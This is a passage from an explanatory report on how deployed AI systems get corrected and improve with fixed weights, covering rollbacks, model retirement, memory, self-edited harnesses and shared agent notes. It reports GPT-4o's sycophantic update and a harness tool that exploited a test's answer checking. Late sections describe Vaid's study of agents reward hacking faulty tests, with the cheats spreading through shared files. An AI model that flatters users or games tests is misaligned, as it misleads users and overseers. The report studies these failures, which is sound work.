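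Few developers could copy the whole arrangement. Cursor runs both the editor and the model, and it ships Composer's updates through Auto, a setting that chooses the model for the user, so Auto users receive corrections without doing anything. Most feedback arrives within an hour because the tasks are short. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a person checks the result. Developers would then get fewer but clearer reactions and collect data more slowly. Feedback on the bank's agent would be slower still, since the bank might discover a wrongly rejected refund only when the customer complains weeks later.

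### Corrections that need no new training

A developer can also change the system around a hosted model, or return to weights it has already tested. Both skip the slowest steps of a correction. OpenAI did both in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

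OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a rare day-by-day account of a correction. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt change came a little over three days after the rollout began, and the return to the previous version was complete after about five.

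The update had come out of a much slower process. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, about one every ten weeks. For each, it tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. One change in the April update was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

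OpenAI could have noticed the sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its tests measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test results, and later called this the wrong decision. Counted from the A/B test, the delay was longer than five days. The episode also shows that users' reactions can be an unreliable warning, since the people who tried the sycophantic version preferred it.

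OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update quickly because a good version from the previous week was available. A developer that finds a fault long after it appeared may have no recent version without it. OpenAI could hardly have removed the goblins by returning to a model from before November 2025, since users would have lost every improvement made since. Rolling back GPT-4o also discarded the update's improvements, such as its fresher data. A rollback doesn't repair the training process either, so the fault can return with the next model. On 2 May, three days after the rollback, OpenAI was still working out what had gone wrong and adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

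Developers can change a model's instructions even more quickly, but a line that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT's instructions doesn't affect a bank that writes its own instructions for the same model. Changing the instructions also leaves the tendency in the weights, so an unusual request may bring it out again.

Developers can also use filters. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safety classifiers, separate models that check a conversation for dangerous content and can stop an answer. A developer can retrain a small classifier without changing the main model. Classifiers work best on content that is easy to recognise, such as instructions for making a weapon. They work much less well on a fault like excessive agreement, where each answer may look harmless and the problem is a pattern across many answers.

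A developer can also shut off a hosted model completely. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after an interruption, according to a notice on the same Anthropic page. Shutting off a model also removes its useful behaviours, so a developer will seldom do it for a small fault.

### Waiting for customers to move

New weights don't help customers who stay on the old ones. The best data on how quickly customers switch come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes requests from other companies' software to hundreds of models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* covers traffic from more than 200,000 teams over the seven months to April 2026. Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic in its first full month, although the older versions remained available. In the Opus family, most traffic was on version 4.1 in October, on 4.5 in January and on 4.6 in April, when the newer 4.7 already had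 about a quarter. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026) found that within four days of its arrival, Fable 5 was receiving 22% as many requests as Opus 4.8.

Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports a later figure from Vercel, which puts the half-life of an AI model at six weeks and most traffic on models less than two months old. If a model loses half of its remaining traffic every six weeks, the share left after $t$ weeks is

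$$S(t) = 2^{-t/6}$$

Half of the traffic then moves within six weeks, 90% within about 20 weeks and 99% within about 40. These figures assume a steady half-life, which is a simplification. The last customers may leave more slowly because they include those who find it hardest to switch.

An older model's share of traffic can fall even if few customers have stopped using it. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, K3 handled nearly two-thirds of all Kimi tokens on the gateway within two weeks and 82% by the last week of the month. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* found that most of K3's traffic was new demand. Total Kimi traffic more than quadrupled, while traffic on the older Kimi models fell only slightly. If those older models had contained a fault, nearly as many requests as before would still have encountered it. A measure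 of correction should therefore include the volume of use remaining on the faulty model as well as its share.

Vercel's figures also give the most weight to the heaviest users. Teams that send more than ten million requests a month regularly use 35 models on average, while those that send a few thousand use about three. A team that uses 35 models has probably designed its software to make any of them easy to replace. Vercel, which sells the gateway, describes switching to a new version as a configuration change.

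Many companies find it hard to replace the model in a working application. VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at organisations with at least 100 employees in October 2026, and 47% said their company had done so during the past year. Marshall reports that 70% of this group needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. For 45%, either performance fell and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the old model. Those that went back lost any correction the new model contained.

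The survey and the gateway data can both be right. Vercel counts all traffic, including new applications that started on the latest model, while the survey asked about replacing the model in an application people already used. The bank's agent is an application of the latter kind.

Part of the difficulty is that engineers write prompts and settings to suit how one model behaves. Opus 5 already checks its own work, so an old instruction to check everything at the end can make it check too much, according to 新智元's summary of Anthropic's guidance. On Opus 5.5, the old way of turning off the model's reasoning step produces an error, and the default effort level is now medium instead of high. Companies that have trained a model further on their own data may have to repeat that training. Ren Zhang of PayPal told VentureBeat that this was one reason the company now does less of this training.

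Switching to a newer model can still save money. In a demonstration by Lance Martin of Anthropic, a prompt written for Opus 4.8 cost 2.45 cents per customer ticket on that model. The same prompt cost 2.02 cents on Opus 5.5, and a version rewritten with Anthropic's tool cost 1.83 cents, with an accuracy of 92%. But a company whose agent already works may not think that saving a few tenths of a cent per ticket justifies weeks of testing, and it may not know that the old model has a fault.

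Retirement eventually forces such customers to move, because requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "legacy" model as one that will receive no further updates but that customers can still use. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027 and recommended Opus 5.5 in its place. Customers therefore have 60 days' notice, and Opus 4.5 will have been in service for about 14 months when it retires. If its traffic halved every six weeks, about a thousandth of the peak would remain by then, though a small share of a popular model's traffic can still be a lot of use. Google Cloud will keep Opus 4.8 until at least 28 May 2027, a year after its release.

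OpenAI moved faster with GPT-5.5, which it scheduled for removal from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October, less than six months after launch. A company that controls the product can choose when to move its users to another model. For a hosted model, the retirement date sets an upper limit on the response delay if the replacement doesn't have the same fault.

### Copies that no update reaches

That limit doesn't exist for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies that other people already have. After the GPT-4o episode, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody could have rolled back an open model in the same way. But people who run a copy can replace it themselves, add their own instructions or retrain it. Some will do so sooner than the developer would, while others may never hear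 of the fault.

Open-weight models have quickly become a large part of the market. They handled 11% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026 and 29% in June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they reached 56% in August. These figures cover only one company's traffic, and the cheap models that dominate it process many tokens for little money. In June, open-weight models accounted for less than 4% of spending on the gateway.

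Corrections can still reach use counted in the 56%, because a request through the gateway normally goes to a firm that hosts the model. That firm can install a new version, or the customer can choose another model. The hardest copies to correct run on private machines, where Vercel can't count them and the developer may not know they exist. Because some of those copies may never change, the average response delay for an open-weight model has no definite value. A developer can instead estimate what share of the known use has moved to a corrected version after 30, 90 and 365 days, and list private copies separately as unknown.

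## How much a system improves with its weights fixed

An agent can improve while its model stays the same, whether or not the model will later be corrected. Some private copies of open-weight models never will be. In experiments published in 2026, changes to memory or harness raised agents' scores by 0 to 44 percentage points, with the biggest gain on tasks the agent had already practised. Ordinary harness updates have a weaker record. One coding harness did not become clearly better at fixing bugs over 35 releases.

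### Early estimates in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on techniques that improve a language model after its first large training run, such as giving it a calculator or asking it to reason step by step. Researchers had tried these techniques on different tests, and ten points on a maths test may mean more or less than ten points on a reading test. The paper therefore converts every gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used in the first training run.

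Their *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a developer would have to increase that compute to get the same improvement. To calculate it, take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score, then add the technique and measure again. Next, estimate the compute $C'$ that a model of the same family would need to reach the new score without the technique. The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

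Google trained two versions of its PaLM model, with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute (540/62). *Chain-of-thought prompting*, which puts examples of step-by-step reasoning into the prompt, improved the smaller model's results on a set of school maths problems more than switching to the larger model would have. On those problems, the technique had at least the same effect as a ninefold increase in training compute.

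Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the same work, summarizes it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The summary estimates that some techniques improve a model by the same amount as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times, for less than 1% of the training cost. That figure covers only the one-off work of adapting the model, and running the improved system can cost far more than before. Many of the techniques also involve a little retraining, so they don't count as deployment-time gains. The table gives examples of techniques that retrain the model and techniques that don't.

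| Technique | Weights | Gain in training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | fixed | about 2 to over 26 times, depending on the test | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | fixed | over 9 times on several tests | about 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions | fixed | over 10 times on a programming test | about 80 times higher |
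| Toolformer, a model taught to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | retrained | none to over 20 times, depending on the test | unchanged |
| WebGPT, a model taught to use a web browser | retrained | over 13 times on a question-answering test | unchanged |

A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute, because more training improves almost everything, while a calculator improves only arithmetic. Toolformer had a translation system among its tools and still didn't translate significantly better. The measure also fails when the plain model can't do a task at all, because there is no starting score to improve on. This is the case for an agent that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. They found smaller gains from chain-of-thought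 prompting when they checked it on more recent models.

They still drew a practical conclusion that has remained sound. Training a leading model was so expensive that few organisations could do it, but many could afford to improve one after release. A developer should therefore leave a safety margin and add protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, because others may make the model more capable later.

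### Practising the same cases

These estimates compare a model with and without an existing technique, so they don't show whether a system improves through use. To test that, an experimenter keeps the weights fixed, gives the agent the same tasks several times and lets only its memory or harness change between rounds. A control version attempts the tasks equally often but keeps nothing between rounds.

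The control is necessary because scores also move by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a simulated customer may explain a problem well in one round and badly in the next. If the learning agent solves $m_1$ tasks in the first round and $m_n$ in the last, and the control solves $c_1$ and $c_n$, the gain from learning is

$$G = (m_n - m_1) - (c_n - c_1)$$

Tablan and colleagues followed this plan in their banking experiment. In each case, the agent talks to a customer played by GPT-5.2. In 96 of the 97 cases, a program alone determines whether the agent succeeded, by checking that the bank's database ended up in the right state. The agent starts without the bank's rules and has to find them among the policy documents. The test is hard, with the best published results around 25%.

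Besides the control and the agent that received the correct steps after a failure, they tested one that learned only whether it had succeeded, much as a bank might learn from a customer who confirms that the problem is solved. With Mistral Large as the model, the three versions solved these numbers of cases:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
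| Notes from verdicts | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Notes from verdicts and corrections | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

The average success rate over the four rounds was 0.064 without notes, 0.103 with verdicts and 0.170 with corrections. These averages understate what the agents could do by the end, because they include the first round, when the memory started empty. In the fourth round, the agent with corrections solved 24% of the cases, compared with 7% for the control. By the formula above, the agent with corrections gained (23 − 9) − (7 − 6) = 13 cases, and the agent that received only verdicts gained 8.

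Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, gained more. Its average rose from 0.248 without notes to 0.397 with corrections. The agent with corrections went from 26 cases in the first round to 48 in the last, while the control went from 22 to 24, so the agent with corrections gained 20 more cases than the control. This is evidence against the idea that memory only makes up for a weak model. A better model may follow written rules more reliably, though two models are too few to establish that.

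Most of the learning depended on someone supplying the right answer. With Mistral Large, the control never solved 84 of the cases. The agent with corrections solved 22 of those at least once, and the agent with verdicts solved 5. An agent told only that it failed can record what to avoid, but it still has to find an answer that works.

The agent with corrections solved more cases than the agent with verdicts, but less consistently. When the agent with verdicts solved a case, it solved the same case again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent with corrections and 61% for the control. A bank might prefer an agent that solves fewer cases more reliably, especially where a mistake moves a customer's money.

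The choice of measure can even hide learning. The benchmark that supplied the cases uses a strict reliability test that counts a case only if the agent solves it in every round. All three Mistral agents scored 3 out of 97 on this test. If an agent fails a case in the first round, learns the rule and then succeeds three times in a row, the case still doesn't count. Researchers looking for improvement through use should therefore report each round separately.

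### How much the agent had learned

The notes from corrections were close to an answer key, because the agent had to copy the correct actions into each rule word for word. A program rejected any note that left out a decisive detail, such as the name of a card or an amount, and listed what was missing.

Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than look up answers. Each round was a new conversation, and the agent never saw the simulated customer's case description, so it had to recognise the situation from what the customer said. Their better evidence comes from a test in which they froze the notes each model had built up from corrections and let the other model read them but not add to them. Mistral Large's score rose from 0.064 to 0.289 with Sonnet's notes, well above the 0.170 it averaged while building its own. Sonnet's score rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with Mistral's notes, though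 Mistral had been by far the weaker agent.

Mistral gained more from borrowed notes than Sonnet did, mainly because Sonnet had solved 49 cases that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only 7 that Sonnet never did. On those cases, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts when using the other's notes, although Sonnet's figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 7 cases. Mistral with Sonnet's notes also scored slightly above Sonnet without notes. This looks like the kind of result that Davidson and colleagues converted into an equivalent amount of compute, but their measure compares models of the same family, and these two come from different companies.

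The exchange shows that the notes contained facts about the bank's cases and not just phrasing that suited one model. But the first round suggests that the notes mostly didn't help with new kinds of case. The agent worked through all 97 cases once before repeating any, so when it reached the last few it had notes from nearly all the others. It still did about as well in that round as the control. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each case in the benchmark depends on its own rule. In a real bank, where one rule might settle many cases, notes from one case could help with more of the others.

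Tablan and colleagues ran each version only once, so their statistical ranges, such as a gain of 0.057 to 0.157 in Mistral's average with corrections, account for the choice of cases but not for variation between runs. To save money, they didn't test Sonnet with verdicts alone.

All three authors work at The Memory Company, which makes the system they tested. They published their code, prompts and the outcome of each attempt, so others can check the scores. Their commercial interest is more of a concern in the test's design, because repeated cases with perfect corrections are about the best conditions a memory system could have. A bank should probably treat the result as an upper estimate for this type of memory and test such a system on its own cases.

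The experiment also doesn't show how quickly a system would improve in calendar time. Four rounds could take an afternoon at a bank that faces the same problem every hour, or most of a year at one that faces it once a quarter.

### Skills that an agent rewrites

In *Memento-Skills*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on questions it hadn't practised. The agent kept a library of skills instead of short rules, and each skill was a folder of written instructions and code. After a wrong answer, the agent looked for the skill most responsible and rewrote it. It then tried the new version on a made-up test case and restored the old version if the new one failed. If a skill kept failing, the agent redesigned it or wrote a new one.

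The agent ran on Gemini-3.1-Flash and started with five basic skills. It practiced on 788 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions written by experts, and its library grew to 235 skills. It then answered 38.7% of 342 new questions from the same exam correctly, compared with 17.9% for a version that could find and use skills but never improved them. The new questions came from the same eight subjects as the practice questions, and skills refined on one biology question often helped with another.

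The practice scores rose from 30.8% to 54.5%, with the largest gain at the first retry. They overstate what the agent learned, because it was retrying questions after a judge with access to the correct answers had marked it wrong. Scores on the new questions are a better measure, and they also show a large improvement.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, the full system scored 66.0% on 65 new questions and the comparison version 52.3%, a difference of about nine questions. Zhou and colleagues also found that the agent never used most of its improved skills on the new questions, because nothing similar enough came up. It's hard to say where the extra correct answers came from, and with so few questions, chance may account for some of them.

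Zhou and colleagues left the language model unchanged but trained a small separate model to choose which skill to use, so the system as a whole didn't strictly have fixed weights. Which weights stayed fixed matters when comparing deployment-time gains, because a company can retrain a small helper model much more easily than the main one.

### Agents that edit their own harness

Engineers usually revise the rest of an agent's harness by hand. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model do this itself. Their method repeats a cycle of attempting tasks, studying the failures, proposing changes and testing them.

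The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system records each step it takes and whether it succeeds. The system then groups failures that seem to have the same cause. For example, two runs may both end without the required file, but they need different repairs if the agent never started writing the file in one and deleted it in the other. The model receives these groups, along with successful behaviour to preserve and edits it has already tried, and proposes several small changes, each aimed at one cause.

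Each change then goes through a test on two sets of tasks. The model has seen records of its failures on one set but not on the other. Let $\Delta_{\text{seen}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unseen}}$ be the changes in the number of tasks solved. The system keeps an edit only if

$$\Delta_{\text{seen}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{unseen}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{seen}}, \Delta_{\text{unseen}}) > 0$$

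An edit fails if it solves five more tasks in one set but one fewer in the other. If several edits pass, the system combines them and starts the next cycle. It tests the combination only after adopting it, so edits that passed separately could do harm together, as changes that had each looked good did in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with three models on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a computer's command line), SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and AppWorld (tasks that involve several apps). All nine combinations improved. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after.

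| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

The edits were often simple. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore for too long, so its new harness included an instruction to create a first version of the required file early. After 50 tool messages, the harness sent another instruction to stop, summarize the findings so far and take the smallest remaining step. In one task, Qwen3.5 wrote a required program, ran into errors while editing it and then deleted it. Its new harness responded to such errors with an instruction to create the missing file at once.

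These gains are probably somewhat higher than a system would achieve on new tasks, because Zhang and colleagues used results on the unseen tasks to help decide which edits to keep. They also deliberately began with a minimal harness, with a short prompt and a few basic tools. Part of the improvement likely came from advice that an experienced engineer would have included from the start, so a company with a mature harness should expect smaller gains.

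In *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 edited the harness while other models did the tasks. Opus summarised the records of past attempts, planned which parts of the harness to change, wrote the changes and criticised them. A fixed program then made the final decision on each change and rejected any that broke a task the agent had previously solved. The process ran for up to 15 rounds on each of five benchmarks with three models.

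Scores rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the average gain across all 15 was 14.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, went from 53.0% to 97.0% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Chen and colleagues measured these gains on the same tasks they had used to improve the harness, and for most benchmarks they reported the score from the best round.

Choosing the best round inflates a score even if nothing has improved. Suppose a harness never changes, but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 15 rounds will then be about 5 points above the harness's true score on average. This can't explain a rise of 44 points, but it could account for much of a small one.

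Later rounds could also lower scores. On GAIA, the harness for GPT-5.4 scored 73.8% in round 4, no better than at the start, and 49.5% by the end. The check for broken tasks missed the decline because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If an agent's chance of success on one attempt falls from 90% to 60%, its chance of at least one success in two falls only from 99% to 84%. An edit can therefore make the agent less reliable and still pass the check, and these losses can accumulate over successive edits.

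Chen and colleagues avoided the decline by keeping several versions of the harness and sending each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. GPT-5.4 then reached 87.4% and had the same score in the last round. The process used about 108 million tokens, compared with 144 million for the single harness that declined. In another GAIA run, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, some of the apparent progress came from a new tool that exploited patterns in how the test checked answers. Opus found this in the records two rounds later and restricted the tool.

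### Harness releases and what they improve

Engineers still make most changes to the harnesses that people use, and they make them often. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted releases of five coding harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, OpenAI's Codex 12.4, Google's Gemini CLI 10.3, Alibaba's Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, which is older and very widely used, averaged 0.8.

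Release rates depend heavily on what counts as a release. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) counted only stable versions, leaving out trial and nightly builds, up to late August 2026. It found 494 for Claude Code in a year and a half, or about 6 a week; 175 for Codex since April 2025, about 2.5 a week; 192 for Gemini CLI since June 2025, about 3 a week; and 930 for OpenCode, about 15 a week. Even by this count, all four tools were updated far more often than Anthropic releases new Opus or Fable models.

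A new release does not necessarily improve a system's performance. It may translate the menus or fix a bug that the previous release introduced. To measure how releases affect performance, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, which they ran on their own server so that nobody could change it. Each release attempted 50 software repairs twice, for 3,500 attempts in total.

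The share of successful repairs averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. It ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest releases had the best score. Token use rose by roughly 70%, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Newer releases sent the model slightly longer instructions and took 18% more turns to finish. The harness resends the whole conversation at each turn, so token use grows faster than the number of turns.

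Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how search results appear to the model. The changes passed all the project's automatic tests, which check whether the software runs but not how well the agent works.

The study is good evidence against treating frequent releases as steady progress, but it can't rule out a small improvement. With 50 tasks and two attempts at each, chance can easily move a release's score by a few points, so a slow rise of that size could go unnoticed. The study also covers only one harness and one model, and it tests only bug repair, which is just part of what people use such a tool for. Releases with a larger share of new features tended to solve more tasks, so some changes may have helped before later ones cancelled out the gains.

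Harness updates can also change an agent's behaviour a great deal without making it more capable. The agent in this study produced some kind of repair in 52% to 94% of tasks across harness releases, although the model stayed the same. A safety test of the model with one release may therefore miss behaviour that appears with the next, even if the two releases score equally well.

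## How gains spread between agents and through organisations

Agents can learn from one another by reading shared notes, skill files and code, so a lesson one agent writes down can reach every agent connected to the same store. In experiments, shared notes have helped some agents and made others worse, and cheating has spread in much the same way. Companies change how they work much more slowly, often more slowly than developers release models.

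Sharing matters because an agent no longer has to meet every problem itself. Suppose the bank runs 200 copies of its customer-service agent, and each copy meets a certain kind of card dispute about once every 100 days. If the copies keep separate notes, the share of them that has met the dispute after $t$ days is

$$1 - e^{-t/100}$$

which is 26% after 30 days. If they share one store, some copy will meet the dispute within about half a day on average, and all the others can then read what it learned. A wrong lesson would reach them just as quickly.

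### How a lesson reaches another agent

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) calls the agents that add to a shared store producers and the agents that read from it consumers. One agent can be both. Spark, the memory system that Tablan and colleagues used for the banking cases, illustrates how a lesson passes from producer to consumer.

The producer writes its rule only after a case has ended and the feedback has come in. The harness discards anything the producer tries to save during the conversation, since a confident mistake could otherwise enter the store. The producer also writes a title and a question that a future agent might ask in the same situation. Programs then check the rule. One rejects malicious content, another rejects content of little value, and a third looks for an existing rule with the same meaning. If it finds one, the new rule becomes supporting evidence for the existing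 rule.

The rule then stays in the store until a consumer searches for it. Spark ranks search results by relevance and by a trust score, which depends on whether earlier readers reported that the rule helped. Other programs remove outdated rules, settle conflicts and combine related rules into more general ones. No person took part in any of these steps in the banking experiment.

Such filters can't guarantee that a rule is true. The banking agents received perfect feedback, but an agent that draws its own conclusions can stay wrong for a long time. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents kept memory files while exploring a world where they could build towers. After 30 hours, some of them did worse than agents with no experience at all. One agent's file contained the false belief that it had to throw blocks onto a tower instead of placing them. When the researchers erased every mention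 of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. The mistake didn't spread to the other agents because each had its own file.

Skill files are longer than rules and can go wrong in the same way. *SkillsBench* (2026) had one agent write a skill for a task, then had a fresh agent attempt the task in a separate session with only the skill and none of the first agent's reasoning. Across three combinations of model and harness, the fresh agents' success rate on the 87 tasks was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than that of agents with no skills. Skills that people had selected and edited raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

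Agents can write better skills if a system keeps improving the first draft. *Skill∞* (2026) starts with a generic skill and automatically optimises it for the task. Agents with these skills passed 60.7% of attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 56.4% for skills edited by people, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that an agent had simply written for itself. The poor results of the first experiment therefore seem to come from passing on untested drafts rather than from a general inability of agents to teach one another.

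Agents also have to find a good skill before they can use it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first told agents to load the right skills, then let them decide whether to load them, and then mixed in irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially over these steps, although the right skills were available throughout. If a company keeps every lesson its agents write, the agents may use fewer of the good ones.

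### When shared memory helps and when it hurts

*EpiCon* (2026) found that giving one system's memory to another raised scores modestly. Across eleven benchmarks, the average gain was 3.2 points when the receiving system used a different model and 4.2 points when it used a different harness. When the receiving system added experience from 1,000 further questions, the system that built the original memory also did better. This exchange resembles human culture more than a single handover does, because each system built on what the other had contributed.

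The gains can be larger when the new tasks resemble the old ones. In *Synergy* (2026), a fresh agent received the experience that other agents had collected on the same benchmark. The share of tasks with a negative score, which means the agent did more harm than good, fell from 21.28% to 3.78%.

A model can also score lower with another model's memory than with no memory. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemCollab* with two versions of Qwen2.5, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. They built memories from one set of problems and tested the models on others. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy in percent on two sets of maths problems (MATH500 and GSM8K) and two of programming problems (MBPP and HumanEval).

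| Memory given to the smaller model | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| From its own attempts | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| From the larger model's attempts | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |
| From comparing both models' attempts | 67.0 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 74.4 |

The larger model was better at all four kinds of problem, but on every set except GSM8K its notes helped the smaller model less than the smaller model's own notes did. The loss on MATH500 is only 8 questions out of 500, which could be chance, but the loss on HumanEval is more serious. Chang and colleagues think notes mix knowledge about the task with the habits of the model that wrote them. A shortcut that works for a strong model may lead a weaker one into errors.

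The remedy is to compare the two models' attempts at the same problem. The system takes the stronger model's attempt as the good example, unless that attempt failed and the weaker model's succeeded. A model then describes what the good attempt got right and what the other did wrong, and the system stores this as an instruction to do one thing and avoid another. For a new problem, the system supplies only instructions from problems of the same type. The larger model's average over the four sets also rose, from 70.8% to 79.6%.

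Much of this improvement may come from comparing attempts, not from having a second model. When its memory came from comparing several of its own attempts, the smaller model reached 73.3% on HumanEval, almost as high as with both models. On MATH500, however, the second model added nearly nine points.

The banking notes of Tablan and colleagues helped when passed in either direction between two very different models. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on what the notes say. A rule about which card fee the bank refunds is true for any model that reads it, while advice on how to approach a geometry problem may suit only some. The Qwen models are also small and now old, and a stronger model might be better at ignoring advice that doesn't suit it.

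*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), which studied coding agents, traced most of the harm to three causes: memories from a different field that misled the agent, false signs that a solution had worked, and procedures applied where they didn't belong. Larger collections of memories still helped on average. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that when memories were shared between users, some agents applied one user's preferences to another user's task. At the bank, an agent might learn from one customer to send statements by post and then do it for everyone.

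### Cheating by the same route

Agents that copy useful methods from one another may also copy bad ones. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

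Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also tested whether the shared file caused the cheating by writing it in advance and changing one thing at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The 44% was high because agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That instruction alone led 30 of 68 agents working on their own to cheat, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty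 file and no such instruction.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, this time without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Apart from the planted cheater, cheating neighbours were not assigned at random, so the experiments with prepared files are better evidence of causation.

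Cheating carried over to new tasks only under some conditions. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance could explain. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. External memory works more like the handover by notes than like one long conversation. Vaid's results therefore give more reason to worry about agents that can see a working cheat than to expect notes to turn a cheat on one problem into a general habit.

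Some agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. An accepted label may act as permission, but agents can learn even from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Early warnings helped more. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

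Spark's filters might not stop such a cheat, since a rule that passes the test looks like a success. A company can take other precautions without waiting for a new model. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Copying also fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The choice of model matters too, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that a developer's training can also prevent this kind of spread, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and only programming problems.

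### A team of agents and a proof checker

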